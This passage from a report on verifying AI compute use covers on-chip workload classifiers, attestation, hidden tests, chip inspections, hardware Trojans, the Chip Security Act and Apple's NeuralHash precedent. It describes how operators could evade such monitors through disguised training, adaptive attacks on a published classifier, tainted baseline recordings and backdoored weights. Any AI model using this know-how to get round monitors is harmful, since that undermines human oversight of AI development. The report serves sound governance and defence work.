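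Any change to the weights would then invalidate the certificate. A chip that enforced the rule strictly could not train models at all, because training changes the weights at every update, so it would not need a classifier to detect training. It would also reject harmless fine-tuned models. The post proposes requiring certificates only for very capable models, to reduce the burden on researchers. But a chip cannot measure the capability of a model it has never run, so it would need a cruder test, such as model size.

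The post proposes putting the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on GPUs. A check there could reach existing chips quickly, but Nvidia's mining limiter also relied partly on a driver, and Nvidia would have little commercial reason to restrict what its customers can run.

Owners of closed models can also put them in an enclave on a borrower's machine. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a demonstration of this by the institute and Mithril Security. The borrower could use the model without seeing its weights, while the owner received trustworthy usage figures and could switch the model off. The demonstration ran on Intel's general-purpose processors, which made it too slow for practical use. It also gave the owner no control over other models, so a borrower could avoid the restrictions by running an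 open one.

### When the operator is the suspect

Each of these alternatives depends on cooperation or access that a hostile operator can withhold. Provider software requires an honest provider, a probe requires access to the building, and a declaration requires an operator willing to make one. If a smuggler takes a chip to an unknown data centre, none of these conditions holds, but a classifier and control built into the chip remain in place. Rival states have a similar problem even when they know where the chips are, because they may have no cloud company that both would trust to inspect their AI programmes.

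The best argument for hardware depends on the hardware surviving attack. O'Gara and colleagues expect chips that work only with a licence to give countries more confidence in one another's compliance, but they still list protection against state attackers as an open problem. Petrie regards a firmware off-switch as the fastest on-chip version to deploy, but it is also the weakest, and he warns that a sophisticated physical attack on a single point might defeat it. His more secure design needs new chips, and operators can use old ones until the new ones are widespread.

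A regulator could combine a simple control in the chip with evidence from elsewhere. The flexHEG guide describes firmware that needs a regularly renewed licence. The regulator would renew it only after auditors received evidence, possibly from enclave-backed software, that the operator was following the rules. The chip would not have to recognise any workload, and a person would see any false alarm before it stopped anything. However, the regulator would learn only about work done in the monitored software, so it would also have to account for the rest of the chip's time.

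A classifier could also check declared workloads. If an operator declares that 2,000 chips are serving a particular language model, the verifier can record readings from that model under controlled conditions and add them to the classifier's training data. The classifier then checks whether the chips' readings match a known job. This should reduce the clustered false alarms that unfamiliar jobs cause, though nobody has measured by how much.

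The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending attestation and confidential computing, which now exist in a patchwork, to a whole data centre. Outsiders could check tamper-evident security cameras and verifiable records of who entered. This would make physical attacks harder without waiting for every chip to be enclosed, but the operator would have to allow the equipment in and declare the building.

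Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator facing several layers of monitoring has to evade all of them at once. This argument holds better for forged readings than for disguised work. If the operator changes the training program so that the chip really draws power as it would during inference, the counter and the probe will both give the same misleading reading. A second layer helps most against disguise if it measures something different, such as traffic between chips or a declared compute graph.

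Monitoring can also start in software and move to hardware later. The flexHEG guide suggests using enclave-backed software for verification while manufacturers develop more secure hardware, and says automated checks written for the software should work on the hardware if the hardware supplies the same information. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could move from software to hardware with few changes, since a cloud provider's monitoring program and a processor inside the GPU would read the same nine counters.

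## How a regulator would verify the device

If the classifier moved from a cloud provider's software into the chip, a verifier could not tell from the outside of a GPU whether it contained the approved classifier, a sabotaged one or none at all. The verifier would have to answer five questions, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

| Question | Main evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
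| Is the chip genuine? | A signature from a key that the manufacturer certified | Where the chip is, and whether the manufacturer is honest |
| Is the approved classifier loaded? | A hash of the software, in the signed report | Whether the classifier receives true readings |
| Does the classifier work? | Hidden test workloads | How it handles disguises that nobody has tested |
| Has anyone tampered with the chip? | Inspections of a random sample | Whether a handful of chips are altered |
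| Are any chips missing? | A register, compared with production records and physical counts | Whether a factory made chips in secret |

### The attestation exchange

One exchange of messages covers the first two questions. Beforehand, the manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret key, and the verifier works out which hashes the approved software should produce. Gloria Z describes the usual components of attestation, and for a classifier the exchange would go like this:

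1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip reads a register that it filled while starting up. Before running each program, it combined the program's hash with the register's current value, hashed the two together and stored the result. The final value therefore depends on every program and on the order in which they loaded.
3. The chip puts the random number, the register's value and its firmware version into a report and signs it.
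4. The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to the chip's built-in key and on to the manufacturer.
5. The verifier confirms that the random number is the one it sent, that the register has the expected value, and that the firmware version has no known flaws.

If an operator replaced the classifier's weights with ones that label everything as inference, the hash of the weights would change, and so would the register's final value. Reusing last month's valid report would fail too, because that report would contain last month's random number.

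A valid report shows only that someone with a certified key signed it, and that key could belong to a chip that does not exist. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each party monitoring production publish its own table of the chips' public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. A key that appeared in only one table would need an explanation. A valid report also does not prove that the chip that signed it is the one in front of the inspector.

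The hash identifies a program without revealing what it does. Auditors can read published source code, but they also need to know that the loaded program came from that code. The best evidence is a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the code and get an identical file. The parties would probably want the classifier's training to be reproducible too, so that each of them could repeat it on the agreed recordings and get the same hash for the weights. Otherwise a saboteur could hide a backdoor in the weights before the regulator approved them. Rahman and Tajdari's absolute worst case includes a developer infiltrating the regulator and planting a backdoored classifier.

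Attestation at startup also does not show what the software did afterwards. *WarpGuard* (2026) addresses this by recording the path a program takes through its instructions, on both the main processor and the GPU. On one benchmark, detailed tracing had an overhead of 9.3×, while tracing only at the function level reduced this to 1.3×. Tracing a small classifier should take much less computation, since the classifier runs for only a few milliseconds every fifteen seconds.

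### Hidden tests and the rule of three

A chip can load the intended classifier and still fail to detect most training, because the classifier was poor to begin with or does not suit the site. The verifier can check for this by running permitted and prohibited test workloads and comparing the device's classifications with the correct labels. The operator should not know which jobs are tests, or it could make the device work properly only for those jobs. The tests should also check that flagging a job triggers a report or slows the chip.

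Suppose the device misses a share *p* of prohibited workloads. The probability that it catches all of *n* independent tests is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A device with a miss rate of 1% has about a 4.9% chance of passing 300 tests without a miss, and a device with a higher miss rate has a smaller chance. If a device passes all 300, the verifier can therefore be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 1%. This follows the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* tests without a miss. A single miss in 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

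This limit applies only to workloads like those in the test. Three hundred runs of the same program are closer to one test than to 300. Rahman and Tajdari wrote 20 families of disguise. Even if a classifier caught all 20 without having seen them before, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 15% on the share of families it misses. The calculation also assumes that the operator picks a disguise at random, but in practice the operator would look for one that works.

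Three hundred tests are far too few to check the false positive rate. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, each classifying its work every fifteen seconds, a rate of 1% would produce 240,000 false flags an hour. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the verifier would need about three million independent windows of permitted work without a flag. The data centre would produce that many windows in under eight minutes, but they would come from far fewer jobs, so they might not be independent.

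If the device flags permitted work, the developer may not want to reveal that work to show that it was permitted. The flexHEG guide suggests that the developer could instead reproduce the error with a minimal example that contains nothing confidential.

### Monitors that fail silently

If a monitor raises no alarms, the operator may be honest or the monitor may not be working. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor on both declared work and training, using 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200. The monitor learned only the operator's declared work (processing prompts, generating replies and sitting idle) and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including those in which training was disguised in one of five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with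 a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Kimpson trained the monitor only on recordings of reply generation but set its threshold with separate recordings that also included idle time. The monitor scored idle time as unusual, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work, so a verifier would have noticed nothing wrong.

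A positive control, which is a test on work the verifier knows to be training, exposed the fault. The working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training, while the faulty one flagged 0.17%. But easy controls can miss subtler faults. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 recordings used to set the threshold, the monitor completely missed one disguised run but still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training. Hidden tests therefore have to include training that is as hard to recognise as the training the verifier is worried about.

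The recordings of declared work come from the operator's own chips, so an operator who trains a model during the recording can teach the monitor to accept training. Kimpson compares this to a problem in nuclear disarmament. Inspectors can check warheads against a template, a reference measurement from a real warhead, but they must first establish that the template is authentic. Inspectors would likewise have to witness the recordings of declared work. The recordings would also have to come from several days, because monitors based on a few minutes of recording flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

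A classifier trained elsewhere needs testing on site too. Kimpson tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published with *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. One detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it labelled every window of ordinary prompt processing as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of the prompt processing but missed one of the three runs entirely. Kimpson's equipment took about a fiftieth as many samples per second, so this was not a fair test of the classifiers, but a regulator who installed a classifier on unfamiliar equipment could have the same problem.

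All of Kimpson's AI workloads used one small language model on one GPU. An operator with hundreds of models would have to declare far more kinds of work, and inspectors would have to record all of them.

### Whether to publish the classifier

Test workloads have to stay secret to be useful, but it is less clear whether the classifier should.

The case for secrecy is that an operator can study a published classifier. When Rahman and Tajdari let the attacker do this, detection of some disguised training fell to 6%. The flexHEG guide explains that an operator can keep changing a disguise on its own hardware until a public classifier accepts it, but can test one against a secret classifier only by risking detection. Secrecy would therefore help against an operator who fears exposure.

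The case for publishing the classifier is that rivals have no reason to trust one they cannot examine. It might overlook training by an ally, or stop another country's chips during a crisis. An operator would also find it hard to contest a result without knowing how the device produced it. States would probably learn the details anyway. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect states to learn the details of chip factory oversight too, so secrecy there would mostly shut out independent researchers who could find flaws. Rahman and Tajdari released their own classifier and invited others to defeat it.

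A domestic regulator dealing with companies might reasonably keep its classifier secret, at least for a while. The parties to a treaty probably could not, but they could publish the classifier and keep their tests secret. Each state could write its own hidden tests, so it would not have to trust anyone else's.

Rescanning old logs with each new classifier, as in the flexHEG proposal, would keep evaders uncertain even if every version were public, because they could not study future classifiers in advance.

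Simple telemetry would need little storage. Nine readings a second at four bytes each take up about 1.1 gigabytes per chip per year, or 114 terabytes for 100,000 chips. The logs could stay in the data centre if each chip regularly sent the verifier a signed hash of its log, so that the verifier could detect any later changes. If each year's update had an independent 30% chance of exposing a particular disguise, the operator would face a 66% chance of exposure within three years.

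Rescanning would also produce new false alarms about jobs that finished long ago, and an honest operator might no longer have the records to explain them.

### What a mathematical proof could cover

Formal verification proves that a statement holds for every input in a given range, whereas tests check only a sample of cases. The small neural network described earlier, with 19,523 parameters, is a reasonable candidate because it only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, so a program can calculate limits on its output. For example, a unit might multiply one input by 0.5 and another by −0.3, then add the results. If the first input is between 0.8 and 1.0 and the second is between 0.2 and 0.4, the sum must be between 0.28 and 0.44. The program uses the limits from each layer to calculate those for the next, until it reaches the final score.

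An engineer might use this method to prove that measurement errors of up to 2% could not change the verdict on a particular recording of training. The limits get looser with each layer, so the program may have to divide the input range into smaller pieces and check each one. In the worst case this takes a very long time, because each of the network's 96 hidden units is either active or at zero, which allows up to 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) combinations. Within a narrow range of inputs, though, most units stay in one state, which leaves far fewer combinations to check.

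This kind of proof covers only readings close to a labelled recording. Proving that the device detects all training would require a mathematical description of every set of readings that training could produce, on any chip and with any program. Nobody has such a description, which is why the device needs a classifier that learns from examples. If a permitted job and a prohibited job produce the same readings, no classifier that uses only those readings can classify both correctly.

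Analysing the operator's code is limited by Rice's theorem, a result in theoretical computer science which implies that no general method can determine from code alone how every possible program will behave. The flexHEG guide says it is unclear how much this matters for AI workloads, and logging the operations that a chip performs avoids the problem. But neither code nor logs can show whether a use complies with a rule that depends on the user's purpose, as in the earlier example of a search for vulnerabilities. Such a rule is also much harder to state formally than a limit of 10^26 operations.

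Formal verification is more useful for the code around the classifier than for the classifier itself, because what that code must do is easier to define. For example, engineers could try to prove that the device always rejects outdated software, and that a score above the threshold always reaches the control. Nvidia already appears to have formally verified the security code on its GPUs' small built-in processors, according to the flexHEG guide. Physical defences are much less suited to mathematical proof, as Aarne and Petrie point out, so the verifier has to inspect them.

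### Inspecting a sample of chips

If an operator has altered 1% of its chips, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all intact is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Inspecting 300 chips therefore gives a regulator about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. This chance depends on the share of chips altered, and the size of the data centre makes little difference as long as it has many more than 300 chips.

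| Altered chips out of 100,000 | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 95,000 |

Aarne and Petrie explain that breaking rules on AI development would require many altered chips. A few could be enough for prohibited fine-tuning, and one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Gloria Z estimates that 100 chips could reach MIRI's stricter threshold of 10^24 operations in about 100 days, so inspectors would have to examine about 2,950 chips within that time. Inspecting a sample of chips offers almost no protection against someone stealing a model through a single chip.

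These figures assume that inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they recognised only half, 300 inspections would have a 78% chance of finding one, and about 600 would be needed for a 95% chance. The verifier must also choose the chips, and the operator must not have time to swap them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each device record when it was switched on and off, so the operator would have to explain any gaps. They also suggest tamper-resistant cameras, installed by a trusted party and placed so that they reveal nothing about the computations.

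Ansari's standard for states is that an attack on the hardware should leave evidence. He takes it from the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material. The agency combines material accounts, inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images so that a state that diverts uranium is likely to leave evidence, although it cannot make diversion physically impossible. For companies and non-state groups, Ansari would require only that defeating the hardware cost more than complying with the rules.

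Kimpson would also treat the monitor's alarms as the IAEA treats anomalies. An alarm would start an investigation, and the operator might have an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in its declaration.

Gloria Z expects verification to be harder for AI than for nuclear technology, because training a dangerous model does not necessarily require rare, detectable materials, and anyone who has the finished model can easily copy it. Evidence of tampering is therefore most useful if inspectors find it before training ends. With annual inspections, a three-month training run that began just after one inspection could finish nine months before the next.

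Ansari considers ordinary inspections possible today. He also cites an auditing framework whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of sampled hardware, but its designers say this level is not yet feasible. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) also lists tamper-resistant hardware and workload verification as unsolved.

### Auditing the hardware

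An intact enclosure shows only that nobody has opened it since it was sealed. A chip that was already compromised by then could pass every later inspection. Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem for this approach, because outsiders cannot see how companies design and manufacture chips. Ansari thinks states pose a more serious threat through the supply chain than through attacks on individual chips, because one change during design or manufacturing can affect an entire production run.

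The hidden change might be a hardware Trojan, a malicious modification to a chip's circuits. Chip designers often license parts of their designs from other companies and send the finished design elsewhere for manufacturing, testing and packaging, so there are many opportunities to insert one. *SALTY* (2025) explains that Trojans usually take up very little space and rarely activate during testing. If a Trojan responded to just one 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. *SALTY* uses AI to search the structure of a chip's design for Trojans, without needing a trusted copy for comparison. This could help check the design, but it would not show whether the factory followed it.

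To check the factory's work, Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices and examining at least some of those under powerful imaging equipment. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. Sampling three in every 1,000 would raise this to 95%. Inspectors would still have to recognise that a sampled device was compromised, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists matching a scanned chip to its published design as an open research problem.

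Simpler hardware would make the comparison easier. The flexHEG guide suggests running some of the checks on an FPGA, whose regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. Users can also load the FPGA with different configurations that do the same job, which makes many Trojans impractical because the attacker cannot predict which circuits will do what.

Verifiers can also watch the chips being made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests cameras, human inspectors and interviews with factory employees. Aarne and Petrie would station a representative of each major bloc in the factory and lock some of the machines so they could produce only the approved design. A different organisation would test the chips. Each batch would go to a randomly chosen testing facility, and each customer would receive a random selection of devices, so a saboteur could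 not direct compromised chips to a particular buyer.

One of Gloria Z's objections is that giving one auditor access to a factory only means that everyone has to trust that auditor. Having several blocs present answers this objection, but it would not help countries that suspect the blocs of colluding.

Publishing the design helps but may not be enough. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, even though experts could read both. They therefore suggest that rival countries design the most sensitive parts together and justify every choice to one another. If that proved impossible, each bloc could make its own security processor to the same specification, and the device would lock itself whenever the two processors' outputs differed. They write that an increase in total overhead from 5% to 10%, for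 example, would not make the idea unworkable.

IFP, a think tank in Washington, argues that companies are unlikely to develop auditable verification hardware on their own. It proposes an open, publicly backed three-year research programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a convincing prototype and agreement on standards. Industry would then have to turn the prototype into a product.

### Counting the chips

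These checks only work on chips that the verifier knows about. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose registering chips with the device, older AI chips without it, data centres, chip factories and some manufacturing equipment. Inspectors would make random visits to confirm that each registered item was in the right place and held by the right party.

The first step would be a register of chips based on chipmakers' sales records. Ansari considers this achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds a chain of custody, in which companies document every transfer and period of storage.

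Inspectors then compare the number of chips they find with the running total in the register. Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 chips, acquires 40,000 and destroys 5,000 under supervision. Inspectors should find 135,000. If they find 134,200, then 800 are missing. At the speed that Gloria Z assumes, 800 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks, so even a discrepancy of 0.6% would matter under a strict treaty. Clerical errors would probably explain some of the missing chips, but inspectors would have to investigate them all.

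A regulator could also use response times to help verify a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed response takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the response arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The timing would identify a chip's region but not its building, and a missing chip would not respond.

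Chips that never entered the register are harder to find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, which could draw on evidence from whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for unexplained buildings in satellite images and to notice when AI researchers suddenly change their habits, which might mean the researchers have joined a secret project.

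MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require operators to switch off known chips if verification falls short. Inspectors or another approved method would continually confirm that the chips stayed off. This would give an operator with valuable chips a strong reason to help inspectors answer the other questions.

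## Law, privacy and who holds the controls

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require a device that identifies what an AI chip is computing. Nvidia's mining limiter suggests that a manufacturer may legally build one into its own products if it tells buyers. The closest measure in the US Congress is the Chip Security Act, but most of the original provisions that could have led to such a device have been removed. MIRI's draft treaty would go far beyond current law by giving inspectors the legal power to keep chips switched off.

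### The Chip Security Act

The original version of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on advanced AI chips before export, starting within 180 days. It would also have required the Commerce Department to assess further mechanisms within a year, including "workload verification methods" and ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and to mandate any it found appropriate within another two years. A classifier connected to a throttle could therefore have become a legal requirement without another vote in Congress. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy interpreted the bill the same way in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, and warned that the mechanisms could give attackers new ways in.

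A House committee approved a rewritten version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. His text, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), no longer mentions workload verification or changing how chips function.

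| Function | Senate bill, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Check location | Compulsory before export | One of several acceptable ways to check for smuggling |
| Identify the workload | Commerce must assess methods | Not mentioned, but Commerce may consider "any other method" against unauthorised use |
| Slow or disable the chip | Commerce must assess methods for illicitly acquired chips | Commerce has no instruction to require it |
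| Monitor chips inside the US | Not covered | Expressly excluded |

Under the June text, an exporter might not have to change the chip. Regular on-site inventories could be enough, as could statements from a reliable US company that it still controls every chip, or the timed exchange with a trusted server described earlier. The text does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need new hardware.

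The bill's clause on kill switches provides that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Supporters overstate this clause. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, claims that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But a manufacturer could still add one voluntarily, and another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. Still, an official who tried to base a kill-switch rule on this Act would have a weak legal case, because Congress had specifically said it was not asking for kill switches.

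A classifier that only sends reports would not hinder the chip, so the clause would not obviously apply to it. Commerce could consider one in a later review of "enhanced" mechanisms, which the House text requires within two years. However, that review is mainly meant to improve compliance with export controls and detection of smuggled chips, and knowing that a chip is training a model does little to show that somebody smuggled it. Commerce would therefore have limited scope to require a classifier, and could do so only for exported chips. The Act would not cover an inference-only data centre in Texas.

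Congress has not yet passed the Act. In November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included it and two other chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that the House had passed a version with no comparable provisions. On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put all three bills in the final package with minimal changes. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, this greatly improves their chances, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, so the Act's kill-switch clause could differ from the June version.

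If the June deadlines survive and the bill becomes law this month, Commerce would have to propose rules by about September 2027 and finish them by December 2027. The first review of enhanced mechanisms would be due by December 2028, and the department could then take until December 2030 to require any of them. On the flexHEG guide's most optimistic estimate, new hardware could start to displace older chips at about that time.

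### Other rules on chips and models

The other two chip bills cover sales and exports, not what a chip computes. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress more say over exports. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

A Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 comes closer to regulating use. It can require a licence when an overseas data centre supplies significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are already on site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would not help much in enforcing the rule, because its readings look the same whether the customer is headquartered in Shanghai or Chicago, so the data centre's customer records would be better evidence.

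Lawmakers have also proposed rules for developers of frontier models, including the FRONTIER Act, for which Representative Lori Trahan published a revised outline in November. Kasanmascheff says it would set minimum national safety measures and mostly leave equally strict or stricter state laws in force. A regulator could conceivably use a chip's signed report as evidence that a developer had followed such rules, but rules for developers do not in themselves require a monitor in the hardware. A law that did require one would have to settle questions these proposals leave open, including which uses are prohibited, how accurate the classifier must be, and who may stop a chip.

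### Location checks are already spreading

A location check and a workload classifier can produce opposite results for the same chip, because a smuggled GPU might be running a harmless climate model and a properly licensed one might be doing prohibited training. Checking location also requires much less information about the operator's business than classifying workloads does. An inspector can settle a dispute about location by visiting the building, but settling one about a workload may require access to the operator's code and data.

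Nvidia had belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, the company announced that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to show US export officials where their chips are. Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

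Fleet Intelligence collects more than locations. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the customer's servers that reads telemetry and sends it to an Nvidia cloud service. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the program also provides attestation. If the telemetry includes the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used, Nvidia could classify its customers' workloads in its own cloud without changing the chips.

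Nvidia has shown no sign of planning to do this, and the program only reads data, so it could not slow or stop anything. It also runs on servers that the customer controls, so it is open to the false readings that a protected classifier is supposed to prevent. But it would make it fairly easy to move from checking location to checking use, because much of the data collection would be in place and a government would only have to ask for a different analysis.

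### Nvidia's objection and China's

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He called such features a gift to hackers and hostile actors (GamingOnLinux, *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025). Nvidia pointed out that hospital CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars depend on its chips.

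Those examples are a good argument against putting the device in every GPU, but a weaker one against a rule limited to data centres, such as the House text, which exempts chips not designed or marketed for data-centre AI. Some of the danger would remain under such a rule, because a hospital may send its scans to an AI model running in a data centre.

In its statement, Nvidia objected to controls that can disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. A publicly documented device that buyers accept as a condition of sale would not be secret, but it would still contain a stop mechanism that an attacker could find. Nvidia's own Sentry also has a stop mechanism, which the company sells as a safety feature, but the customer decides when to use it. Nvidia therefore seems to object to outsiders controlling a customer's chips rather than to off-switches in general.

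The company's statement came after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). The allegations concerned the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. According to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips, and it demanded documents about the supposed backdoor. Nvidia denied that any such function existed.

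Whether or not the accusation was sincere, it shows how a rival government could respond to a real device. China objected to a kill switch that Nvidia says does not exist, so it would be unlikely to accept a classifier whose verdicts and updates Washington controlled. Chinese buyers would also have another reason to choose domestic chips, which would not contain the device. The House text would partly address this problem by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness and foreign chips had become common enough. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

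Reber also cited the Clipper Chip as a warning, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. The US government proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Two government agencies would each have held half of every chip's key, so neither could listen in alone. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. Few people wanted the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it.

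The precedent has two lessons for an on-chip classifier. Splitting a key between two agencies of one government protects people from a rogue official but does not reassure anyone who distrusts that government. A flaw in the control mechanism may mainly help the people the mechanism is supposed to control and leave honest users with the extra risk.

### A stolen key or a bad update

The danger from a stolen key depends on what the key authorises.

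| Key | If someone steals it | If its holder loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues operating licences | Prohibited work can continue with forged permission | Chips stop as their licences run out |
| Sends stop commands | The thief can disable chips | Nobody can stop a chip |
| Signs updates | The thief can approve every workload or block every workload | Nobody can fix the classifier |

Reber's warning about hackers applies most directly to stop commands and updates. A stolen licence key is more useful for running prohibited work than for shutting down a rival's data centre, so Petrie's licences are safer against sabotage than a direct stop command. However, the authority that issues them must never lose its key or stay offline for long.

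Both dangers have precedents. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials, according to a 2024 report by the US Cyber Safety Review Board. One of the officials was the Commerce Secretary, whose department would run the Chip Security Act. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

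Requiring several parties to sign each update would make a stolen key less useful, but it might not catch an honest mistake, since all the signers could approve the same faulty file. Gradual release would help more with such mistakes. If a regulator first installed an update on 1% of a fleet of 100,000 chips and waited a day, a fault that stopped every updated chip would stop only 1,000. The other 99,000 would run the old classifier for another day, which matters little when a new disguise would take weeks to benefit its user.

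### Apple's plan to scan photographs

The fear that a narrow check could grow into general surveillance has a close precedent. In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photographs for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud storage. A neural network called NeuralHash would run on the phone and turn each photograph into a short number. Apple trained it to give the same number to slightly altered copies of an image, such as resized or compressed ones. The phone would compare each photograph's number with an encrypted list derived from images that child-safety organisations had already identified.

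The phone would attach an encrypted voucher to each uploaded photograph without determining whether the photograph matched. Apple could open the vouchers for matching images only after an account had about 30 matches. Human reviewers would then look at the images. If they confirmed the matches, Apple would disable the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such cases. Account holders could appeal. Apple calculated that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year.

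Apple's plan included stronger privacy protections than most proposals for AI chips do, but it still met widespread opposition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against it, and more than 90 civil society organisations asked Apple to abandon it. Two Princeton researchers, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, had built a similar system and concluded that the technology was dangerous. In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), fourteen security researchers, including Blaze, argued that scanning on users' devices creates serious risks of surveillance and abuse.

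Most of these critics accepted Apple's aim but objected that the same software could search for anything, including banned political images if a government supplied their hashes. Apple replied that it would refuse such demands, use only hashes supplied by at least two organisations under different governments, and ship the same list to every iPhone so that outsiders could check for changes. These measures would have made it harder to add hashes secretly, but the safeguard still depended on Apple continuing to refuse governments that could ban its products.

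Researchers also found a version of NeuralHash already in Apple's software. Within two weeks of the announcement, they had extracted it and produced unrelated images with the same hash. Apple answered that this was not the final version, and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. It postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. In August 2023, Apple's Erik Neuenschwander defended dropping it in a letter to a child-safety group. He repeated the critics' main argument, that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, and added that it could create new opportunities for data thieves.

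An AI data centre has a weaker claim to privacy than a person's photo library, and governments already inspect many kinds of industrial site. A device that reads power and memory use once a second would also reveal much less than one that examines photographs. But an on-chip classifier is harder to justify in other ways. It has to classify jobs it has never seen, while Apple's NeuralHash only looked for copies of known images. It could also disable the chip, whereas Apple's system would have reported people without disabling their phones. Apple could drop its plan when the public objected, but an operator could not opt out of a device required by law.

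Limiting what a classifier can read is probably the strongest protection against its spread to other uses. An update of a few kilobytes could change a classifier from detecting training to detecting cryptocurrency mining, and the law could change just as quickly. But if the hardware gives the classifier only slow readings of power and utilisation, no update can make it read users' conversations. Enforcing a rule against help with cyberattacks would require access to text or activations, and an ordinary update could make a device with that access search for political speech. A regulator worried about surveillance might therefore accept a monitor that detects only training, even if the companies that run the models were left to deal with other harms.

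### Who should hold the keys

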